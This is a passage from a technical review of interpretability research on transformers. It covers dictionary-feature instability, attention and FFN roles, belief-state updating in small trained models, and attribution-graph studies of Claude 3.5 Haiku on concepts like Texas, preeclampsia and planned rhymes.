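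Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the same FFN in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features. If dictionaries for neighbouring layers differed as much, a layer that changed nothing would appear to replace most of its features. The figure may not apply to Gemma's dictionaries, since they found that the overlap between runs depends on the type of autoencoder.

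*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies when this problem would go away. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to find nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. Some older dictionary-learning methods often meet this standard, but sparse autoencoders do not in practice. Automatic labelling can also produce plausible explanations even for random features, so a readable label does not guarantee that a feature is meaningful.

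Barez and colleagues report that common features with a clear meaning tend to recur across runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next token. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but together they span similar subspaces in every run. Comparing subspaces before and after an FFN may therefore be more reliable than comparing single features. The instability of rare features makes contextual hypotheses harder to study, since a hypothesis that fits only an unusual text would probably be represented by a rare feature.

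So a single feature that seems new could easily be an artefact. The evidence that it is new is much stronger if the feature recurs in several dictionaries, a probe cannot read it from the residual stream before the FFN, and it disappears when researchers remove the FFN's output. The helix for sums in GPT-J is better evidence than most dictionary features because the researchers looked for a specific mathematical structure and tested whether the model used it. The trend across layers is also more credible than any single feature because it appeared in both Gemma and Llama, although dictionary quality could vary with depth in both.

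### Synergy in the middle layers

Synergy is the information that components give only together, and measuring it requires no dictionary. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured it in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They gave the models tasks ranging from grammar correction to abstract reasoning and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they then measured how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next.

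The synergy score for a pair of heads is the information that only the two together provide, both before and after this step. The redundancy score is the information that the two heads share at both times. Heads in the middle layers had relatively high synergy, while those in the first and last layers had relatively high redundancy. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

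Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. Training the more synergistic half improved accuracy more than training the redundant half or a random half. The choice of half made no significant difference when the model learned from worked solutions instead.

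Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, computed similar scores for Qwen3-8B as it solved ten school mathematics problems, calling synergy "composition" and redundancy "preservation". Heads with more composition than preservation were again concentrated in the middle layers, and four other models showed the same general pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, removing these heads reduced accuracy most, and removing heads with more preservation than composition reduced it least.

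These results are mostly about attention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure ordinary FFNs, which they name as a limitation. They did measure the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are FFNs, and found the same peak in the middle layers. However, each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its recorded output may partly reflect how the model routes tokens to experts.

When Zhang and colleagues scored FFNs alone, composition increased gradually with depth and was strongest in the later intermediate layers. The pronounced peak in the middle layers appeared only when they included attention, so it is poor evidence that FFNs there are especially active in combining information.

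Both studies also reduce each output vector to its length, which discards what the vector represents. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. If a head carried information about Poland at one token and about the colour silver at the next, the two outputs would count as identical in its score if they had the same length.

The formula for redundancy raises a further problem. Both studies set redundancy to the smaller of the amounts that the two heads provide individually, which, as Riedl and Rosas note, may only be an upper bound. Suppose each of two heads is strong throughout a text or weak throughout it, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each head then gives 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they give 2 bits. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant, even though the heads share nothing. With the standard equations for two sources, this gives

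Un₁ = Un₂ = 1 − 1 = 0
Syn = 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

The heads therefore appear to have 1 bit of synergy although neither affects the other. Zhang and colleagues' score applies the rule to the current and next states at once. For this pair, their formula gives a composition score of 2 bits and a preservation score of 0, and negative terms elsewhere keep the total at 2 bits. Heads that work independently can thus score as highly compositional. The ablations show that high-scoring heads matter, but not that they matter because they combine information.

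### The same rule with different words

Zhang and colleagues' probes provide better evidence of abstract features because they test what the vectors represent. The researchers wrote sequences that followed patterns such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat", "oil pig pig oil"), using two vocabularies with no words in common. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so the probe could not succeed by recognising particular words.

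The probe was most accurate in the middle layers, where a similar probe became worse at identifying the visible word. Different sequences with the same pattern also had more similar representations there. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer. The later layer's output changed most when the subtracted contribution came from a middle layer, so later computation seems to depend on what the middle layers add.

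The probes use everything a layer adds to the stream, so they cannot show whether attention or the FFN produced the pattern. Attention must have brought together information from different positions, but an FFN could then combine "the first and last words match" with "the middle words match" to produce ABBA. Probing the stream just before and just after the FFN would show whether the FFN made the pattern easier to detect.

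### What an FFN strengthens and what its neighbours undo

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much each word in a text contributed to the vector at each position, before and after the FFN. An FFN can change these contributions because attention has already mixed other words into the FFN's input vector. The study covered 11 BERT-type models, along with GPT-2 and OPT, which generate text, but these models are now old and small.

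Each word's effect on the FFN's output is hard to calculate because the activation function makes the FFN's response to several words together differ from the sum of its responses to each. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that gradually increases all the words' contributions from zero to their actual size and adds up each word's effect along the way.

They then examined the 50 pairs of tokens that the FFN strengthened most in each layer of BERT and GPT-2. Many were parts of the same word or of a longer expression. In BERT, the strengthening correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how strongly the two tokens were associated in Wikipedia, so the FFNs were not simply reinforcing words that tend to appear together. This fits the idea that FFNs combine features but does not establish it, because integrated gradients splits the credit for a joint effect between the words.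 A detector that needs both words can therefore look the same as two separate effects.

Components next to the FFN weakened its effect. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the FFN through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the FFN's output. The normalisation that followed also shrank a few dimensions in which the FFN's output was unusually large. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the ranking of words by contribution changed, with 0 meaning no change. The FFN's average effect was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, but fell to 0.09 and 0.02 without the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrank most.

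They think this may mean some of the processing is redundant. But a small addition in a new direction could strongly affect later layers while hardly changing the ranking of words. GPT-2 also normalises only the copy of the stream that a component reads, so the FFN's full output remains in the stream. Laptev and colleagues later showed in Gemma that removing a single FFN feature can switch off the matching feature in the stream, which suggests that at least some of these additions are not redundant.

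### Attention without FFNs

Another way to find out what FFNs contribute is to study transformers without them. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a network of only attention layers, without FFNs or residual connections, the vectors at all positions can very quickly become nearly identical. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank at most one.

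Attention produces weighted averages, which tend to make vectors more alike. When vectors are more alike, their attention weights become more alike too, so the next layer brings them even closer together. If r_l measures how far the vectors in layer l are from being identical, the proof gives

r_(l+1) ≤ c r_l³

where c depends on the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, it can be at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The proof guarantees collapse only when the weights and initial differences are small enough, but in experiments Dong and colleagues saw it more widely.

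Residual connections had the largest effect in their analysis because they let the original vectors bypass attention. FFNs can slow the collapse by magnifying differences between vectors. But an FFN applies the same function at every position, so once two vectors are identical, it cannot make them different again.

Later studies support the importance of residual connections. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates how strong these connections and the initial weights must be for an untrained transformer to avoid collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes small language models with 12 or 24 layers that collapsed when researchers changed the strength of the residual connections during training. The models still had all their FFNs, so FFNs alone do not prevent rank collapse.

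In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) argues that residual connections are generally enough to prevent collapse, and that the essential role of FFNs is to generate new features. He proves that adding attention's output to the residual stream increases the rank for almost every input that doesn't already have maximum rank. However, exact rank counts even tiny differences, so a set of vectors can have high rank even when the vectors are almost identical.

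His argument for the role of FFNs is less convincing. He writes that no stack of attention layers can produce directions outside the span of the original embeddings, but his proof about rank relies on an example in which attention produces such directions. He also argues that attention is approximately linear for small changes to its input. But so is any smooth function, including an FFN with a smooth activation, so this does not distinguish attention from FFNs.

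Rank is also a poor measure of which features a layer has computed. Suppose the stream contains two features, a and b, and has an empty direction. An attention head that copies the value of a from the previous position into that direction can raise the rank by one. An FFN that writes the XOR of a and b there can raise it by the same amount, but only the FFN makes the XOR readable.

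## Updating beliefs about hidden causes in small trained transformers

With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what a model should have computed by a given layer. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a random process with hidden causes and training a transformer on the text it generates. They can then use probability theory to calculate the correct odds of each cause after every token, and check whether the transformer represents those odds and whether they appear before or after an FFN.

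### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. The hidden state is the current place in the pattern. A reader who starts partway through does not know the place at first but can work it out from the tokens. If the reader sees "0 0", the second 0 must be the fixed one, so the next token is 1.

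A belief state is the list of probabilities that the correct calculation gives to the hidden states after the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then seeing token x changes it to

η' = η T^(x) / (sum of the entries of η T^(x))

The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Dividing the new probabilities by their sum makes them add up to 1. This update applies Bayes' rule once per token.

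A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. In the example, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "0 1" and "1 0". But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. One might expect a model trained only to predict the next token to ignore this difference.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The correct belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle. Using linear regression, the researchers found this fractal in the 64-dimensional residual stream. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the fractal in the other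 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre, so the method does not produce a fractal from any data.

The researchers also used a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Using regression, the researchers could not recover these belief states from the last layer, but they could from the combined vectors of all layers. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore kept information about hidden causes that it did not need to predict the next token.

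### What attention adds up

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied where in the network these belief states arise. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3, each with one or two attention heads followed by an FFN with 256 neurons. In a one-layer model, the FFN causes any change between the residual stream after attention and the final residual stream.

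Bayes' rule works through a text in order, and the effect of each token depends on the belief state that earlier tokens produced. A single attention layer handles all the tokens at once, and the information it takes from one token cannot depend on the others. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating would look like under this constraint. At position d, it gives

r_d = π + Σ [π T^|z_s T^(d−s) − π], summed over positions s from 1 to d

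Here π is the belief state before any tokens, and z_s is the token at position s. The matrix T^|z_s updates the belief state on that token alone. T is the matrix of transitions between hidden states, and its power T^(d−s) accounts for possible changes of state in the steps since. Each bracket is the correction to the belief state from observing only that one token. The formula adds up these corrections as if they were independent.

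In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and each step multiplies the correction from an earlier token by 1 − 3x. If x is 0.15, a token's influence should shrink to 55% of its previous value with each step. The trained attention head's weights fell by about this factor per position and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors the head added pointed towards the triangle's three corners, one for each token.

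The formula also predicts when one head will not be enough. If x is 0.5, the hidden state changes at every step, so evidence that the process is in state 1 now is evidence that it will not be in state 1 at the next step. The correction has to switch sign at each step, but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head did worse in such cases and represented the belief states incompletely. With two heads, the model learned vectors pointing in opposite directions, and the combined pattern matched the prediction.

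After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal that looked like the one the formula predicts and unlike the correct belief states. The correct fractal appeared after the FFN.

### Why the sum is wrong

A simpler case shows what the FFN has to fix. Suppose a hidden cause is either A or B, never changes, and is equally likely to be either at the start. Each observation points to the true cause 80% of the time. One observation of A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding the same correction for a second observation gives

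0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1

which is impossible for a probability. Under Bayes' rule, two observations of A have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the cause is A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is B. The correct answer is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

| Observations | Sum of corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, A | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| A, A, B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
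| A, A, A | 1.4 | 0.98 |

Each sum in the table corresponds to one correct probability, so an FFN that sees only the sum can still find the right answer. For up to two observations, two neurons are enough. If s is the sum, the stream after the FFN would be

s − 0.53 ReLU(s − 0.8) + 0.53 ReLU(0.2 − s)

For two observations of A, the first neuron gives 0.3 and the second gives 0, so the result is 1.1 − 0.53 × 0.3 = 0.94. The second neuron does the same for two observations of B. Three observations of A would need another neuron, because these two would only reduce 1.4 to 1.08.

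The correct belief depends on the two observations jointly. The earlier measure, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), would be zero if the observations simply added their effects, but here it is 0.94 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.16.

Attention could avoid impossible probabilities by adding log-odds instead. Each observation of A would add ln 4, or 1.39, so two would give 2.77, which is a probability of 0.94. However, the model has to predict the next observation, not the cause. The log-odds that the next observation will be A are 0 at the start, 0.75 after one A and 1.18 after two. The second observation adds less than the first, so the final matrix cannot get the right prediction from a plain sum. Something before it has to make a non-linear adjustment.

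In Mess3 the errors can be smaller because old evidence fades. If x is 0.15 and each state emits its own token 60% of the time, the formula and Bayes' rule both give a state a probability of 0.60 after one of its tokens. After two in a row, the formula gives 0.75 and Bayes' rule 0.73. In a long run of the same token, the formula approaches 0.93 and Bayes' rule 0.82. If x were 0.05, the formula would approach 2.1, which is too large to be a probability.

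These small differences matter for judging how much the FFN contributes. Piotrowski and colleagues mainly compared plots of the largest patterns in the stream before and after the FFN. Where the two fractals are similar, a linear probe might already read much of the correct belief state before the FFN. Comparing probe accuracy at both points would show how much usable information the FFN adds.

The theory also has gaps. The formula fits the stream after attention best when each state emits its own token 20–60% of the time, and it gets the sign of the embeddings wrong at the first two positions. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the FFN as smoothly warping the representation, stretching some regions and compressing others, but they have not worked out how its neurons do this. Still, a correct representation that appears only after the FFN is good evidence that the FFN computes it, and the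 formula explains why attention alone falls short.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

A three-state process is so small that a model could learn a lot about it from 15 million training tokens. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used tasks with far too many possibilities to memorise. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because they test a model under controlled conditions.

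In one task, a hidden rule, called a bijection, pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, such rules, and training used only 100,000 of them. The model is given some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ of the number of outputs left, which is 4.3 bits at the start and 1 bit when two outputs remain. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched this uncertainty with an average error of less than 0.01 bits (the paper gives both 0.003 and 0.007). A model could have the right amount of uncertainty but spread it over the wrong outputs, so the researchers also compared the full predicted and correct distributions and found them almost identical.

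Another task used a new five-state hidden Markov model for each sequence and described the model at the start of the prompt. The transformer's average error was 0.049 bits. It was trained on sequences with 20 predictions, and its accuracy declined gradually on longer ones.

Agarwal and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time to see which mattered. Removing one head in the first layer severely damaged the model's estimates of uncertainty, far more than removing any other head did. They call it the "hypothesis-frame" head because its keys point in nearly perpendicular directions for different symbols, which gives later layers a separate slot for each candidate. Removing any whole layer, including its FFN, increased the error more than tenfold.

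The bijection task is easier than its 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules suggest. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the model only needs to know which outputs have already appeared, which takes 20 yes-or-no marks. In principle, one attention head could do most of this computation by strongly lowering the score of every output it has seen, which would leave the others equally likely. The result shows that the model tracks the consequences of a very large set of hypotheses, but it need not represent any of them individually.

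The FFNs' contribution is less clear. In two versions of the paper, a figure caption states that FFN layers perform most of the numerical update and that attention mainly routes information. The evidence comes from linear probes that predict the correct uncertainty from the residual stream before and after each component. But the caption defines a negative change as an improvement and then describes a positive change as an improvement, so it is hard to tell what the figure shows. The main text of both versions focuses on attention, and the later version adds comparisons with other types of network.

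Probing for uncertainty in the bijection task also has a problem. If no input repeats, the correct uncertainty depends only on how many pairs the model has seen. A probe could therefore succeed by reading the position in the sequence, even if the vector contained no information about which outputs remained. A better test of the FFNs would probe for each unused output separately.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that "MLPs" fail, with errors of around 0.4 bits. These were entire networks without attention that received the whole context as one long input, not the FFNs inside a transformer, which are also called MLPs. Their failure suggests that a network needs a good way to find relevant items in the context. It does not show that a transformer's FFNs contribute nothing, because those FFNs work on information that attention has already gathered. Attention is not essential for every such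 task either, since Mamba, a type of network that selects what to keep in a running memory, had about half the transformer's error on the hidden Markov models.

### Choosing between types of rule

The type of rule was fixed in the bijection task. In a follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the type uncertain too. For each sequence, they first picked one of two types of rule at random and then picked a rule of that type.

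One type, called an involution, pairs up 16 symbols and swaps the members of each pair. If it turns 3 into 9, it must also turn 9 into 3, which an ordinary bijection would do only occasionally. In one of the paper's examples, two unrelated observations raise the correct probability of an involution from 0.5 to 0.55, and a third that completes a swap raises it to 0.95. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters matched these probabilities with an average error of 0.004. It did about as well when the researchers gave the symbols new arbitrary names in every sequence.

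Rules that involve arithmetic were another matter. Dalal and colleagues tested rules that add a constant, multiply by one, or do both, always wrapping around as on a clock. The errors below are in bits:

| Rule | Tokens with fixed meanings | Symbols renamed in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Swap pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiply, then add | 1.11 | Not reported |

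In the adding task, each sequence with renamed symbols began with a header that gave their order, so the model had all the information it needed. Making the model 112 times larger reduced the error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. But when the arbitrary names stayed the same in every sequence, the error fell to 0.009 bits. The model could therefore learn the task with symbols that weren't numbers, as long as their meanings were stable.

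The model's difficulty seems to be in connecting two steps. A transformer trained only to translate renamed symbols back into numbers soon reached 100% accuracy. One trained to translate a symbol, add a constant and give the answer as a renamed symbol reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that attention suits the swapping task because a head can look up an earlier output that matches the current input and retrieve its partner. They did not check whether the trained model does this, and did not isolate the FFNs. If the FFNs do the addition, as they do in the arithmetic models described earlier, the results would fit an FFN that can apply a learned calculation only to input in a familiar form, since renaming the symbols changes that form. The researchers leave open whether a different training method would succeed for rules that both multiply and add.

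### Recognising a stored process or estimating a new one

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) come closest to separating the selection of a known hypothesis from the construction of a new one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. In a Markov chain, the current state is visible and alone determines the probabilities for the next state.

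A model can predict such sequences in two ways. It can estimate the transition probabilities by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the K training chains generated the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. Retrieval needs less context but fails on chains that were not in the training set.

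Gibson and colleagues traced both methods. Counting relies mainly on two attention layers, which form an induction head. The first lets each position store the state before it, and the second finds positions where the stored state matches the current one and reads what came next. In the trained model, some of this information also passed through the first FFN, but counting does not require that step.

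Recognition and retrieval depend much more on the FFNs. The first attention layer brings each pair of neighbouring states together, the first FFN encodes the pair, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. The second FFN combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i)
prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

Here s_i is the state at position i, λ is the encoding, ψ is the decoding done by the second FFN, and φ_n is the average, which the researchers call a task vector.

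The encoding has to be non-linear. A long sequence that repeats AB and one that repeats AABB both contain A half the time, so if λ added one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, the averages would be the same for both sequences. A neuron that responds only to A followed by B would be active for half of the pairs in the first sequence but only a quarter in the second. This neuron is another conjunction detector, and later layers need it to distinguish between processes.

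To test whether the model uses the task vector, the researchers took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another. The model then predicted the next state with the first chain's probabilities. This makes the vector a good candidate for a contextual hypothesis, because the sequence contains evidence of which chain produced it but no explicit label, and replacing the vector changes the prediction. Linear probes indicated that the vector mostly encodes how likely each stored chain is, not the transition probabilities.

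The method a model learns depends on how many chains it sees in training. With fewer than about 94, it learned to recognise them. With more, it first learned to count transitions but could later switch to recognition. The researchers estimate that above about 7,000 chains the model would never switch, because it could not store and retrieve them all.

The threshold of 94 depends on how quickly the model learns each of the two methods during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped the model memorise by giving the second FFN the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper limit depends largely on the second FFN. In a simplified model, removing one of its hidden layers cut the number of chains that could be memorised by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first FFN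 made little difference.

FFNs can also handle chains they have not stored. The simplified model had no induction head, but with enough different training chains and a large enough task vector, it learned to predict unfamiliar chains almost as well as possible. Its second FFN must therefore have used transition statistics from the task vector. So the same arrangement of FFNs can retrieve a stored process or use an estimate of a new one, depending on what training required.

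### Is weighing hypotheses the same as generating one?

One could say that none of these models generates a hypothesis, because training had already fixed the possibilities. The Mess3 model learned a process with three states and only infers which state is likely. The recognition method chooses from a list of known chains. In the terms used earlier for abduction, both look more like selection than generation, even though the prompt does not list the possibilities.

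This argument is weaker when the possibilities vastly outnumber the training examples. The transformer that counts transitions can use a general procedure to estimate a chain from the context, even if the chain is not stored in its weights, and the estimate may never have occurred in training. This is generating a candidate in a useful sense, although attention performs most of the computation in the usual circuit. The involution model also makes correct predictions for rules it has never seen, but it doesn't need to represent a complete rule to do so.

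Updating beliefs this way doesn't let a model invent a new type of rule, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose the bijection model sees a prompt in which 3 and 5 both map to 9. No bijection allows this, so the correct calculation for its training task would divide zero by zero. A person might suspect that several inputs can share an output. The transformer will still make a prediction, but its accuracy on bijections is not evidence that its prediction will account for this possibility.

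To test for this, researchers would have to withhold a whole type of rule from training and see whether the model can infer it from examples. Gray's experiment with withheld pairs of operations was only a partial test, because the model had been trained on each operation separately and had learned that every rule consists of two operations.

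## Candidate answers and intermediate concepts in large language models

Researchers cannot calculate correct belief states for ordinary text, so to study large language models they choose a prompt whose answer depends on an unstated concept, look for that concept inside the model, and replace it to see whether the answer changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which imitates all of the model's FFNs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the FFN outputs of that layer and every later one. For each prompt, they drew a graph like the one Ameisen and colleagues used for 36 + 59, showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer. They then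 checked the graph by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt contains neither "Texas" nor "Austin". Claude could identify the state and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that lead Claude to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both contributed to features for saying "Austin", but the Dallas features also connected directly to the "Austin" features.

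When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find features for California. Replacing the Texas features with these in the original prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". Claude therefore uses "Texas" to reach its answer, though it also has a shortcut.

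The step from Dallas to Texas looks like recall, since the city is enough to identify the state. The step to Austin is harder to classify. Separate associations with "Texas" and "capital" could add up to favour "Austin", as "cats" and "drink" could favour "milk", but the results would also fit a feature that detects "Texas" and "capital" together.

### A diagnosis inferred from symptoms

Another prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which one other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt did not mention.

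Features for preeclampsia were active anyway, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

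This resembles abduction because Claude represented two possible causes of the symptoms and used one to choose its question. Preeclampsia fits the working definition of a contextual hypothesis well. It is less clear whether Claude produced it by recall or by combination.

In these graphs, a feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose pregnancy contributes 0.7, blood pressure 0.3 and the other symptoms 0.2 in total. If the threshold is 0.5, pregnancy alone activates the feature, and the model has only recalled a well-known complication. If the threshold is 1, the feature requires a combination of inputs. Removing the symptoms one at a time would show which case applies.

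Claude's reasoning was harder to trace in the case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and features were active for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The listed symptoms contributed little to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

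### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude, which writes one token at a time, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it begins the line that will end with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

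Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Claude to write a line ending in "habit" instead. Adding a "green" feature taken from another poem could make the line end in "green". This worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to words before the rhyme, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, or Claude may not always plan ahead.

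"Habit" has nothing to do with carrots, so the rhyme was probably enough for Claude to recall it. "Rabbit" fits both the rhyme and the carrot, and each may have supported it. Either way, Claude did more than retrieve a word, because it also wrote a new line that led up to it.

### Why the graphs credit FFNs

These experiments do not show that FFNs created the new features. The transcoder replaces only the FFNs, and every step between the prompt and the answer in the graph is a transcoder feature, apart from error terms. If attention created a concept, the concept would therefore appear as a transcoder feature, if it appeared at all.

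For example, when a model completes "NDAG", the acronym for an invented National Digital Analytics Group, attention heads carry information from "Digital" to the last position. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the heads' output already points partly towards saying "D", and FFNs then amplify it. The graph shows a transcoder feature for saying "D", although attention may have supplied the direction.

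The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graphs show what information attention moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three dates labelled A, B and C. The graph traced Claude's answer to the "B" beside 1945 but didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the correct date. That crucial step seems to happen in attention, so the method is especially weak at explaining how a model selects from candidates in its prompt.

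Even the layer where a feature appears can be misleading. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features in layer 1.

The transcoder is not a very accurate copy of the FFNs either. When one replaced the FFNs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded the easiest ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The way they changed features also guaranteed that some of the effects they measured on other features would match the graph.

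The changes in Claude's answers are more convincing because they come from the original model. They show that Claude's representations of Texas, preeclampsia and the planned rhymes affect what it writes, whichever component produced them. Geva and colleagues' ablations of early FFNs in older models are separate evidence that FFNs supply facts like "Texas".

### Early guesses

One can also look for candidates by converting the vector at each layer into a prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, did this for four models with the tuned lens, which computes a score for every token as

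W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, norm is the model's final normalising step, and W_U is the matrix that produces its token scores. The matrix A_l and the constant vector b_l come from training the lens to match the model's final predictions.

Gupta and colleagues used Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the last layer. The model later replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. They call this process "guess-then-refine". They argue that a model's best guess is a common word before it has gathered much context.

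A guess of "the" is a poor example of a contextual hypothesis, because the model could make it without using the text. The guess may even come from the lens rather than the model. If early vectors contained no information about the next token, the best lens would ignore them and use b_l to output the model's average prediction, which favours common words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers over applying the model's final matrix directly came from the constant b_l alone. Gupta and colleagues studied different models and report tests of the lens that support their interpretation, but the early "guesses" could still partly reflect how the lens works.

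They also gave the models multiple-choice and sentiment questions, each preceded by four worked examples. The valid answers usually ranked highest by the middle layers, and their order kept changing in later layers. In an experiment that did not depend on the lens, the researchers copied a vector from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but when they copied it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

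So the kind of answer becomes fixed partway through the network. But the prompts had already shown the models which answers were possible, so the models were selecting an answer rather than generating one. Also, on sentiment questions, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer, which looks more like a default than a judgement based on the text.

### Rival features and hallucination

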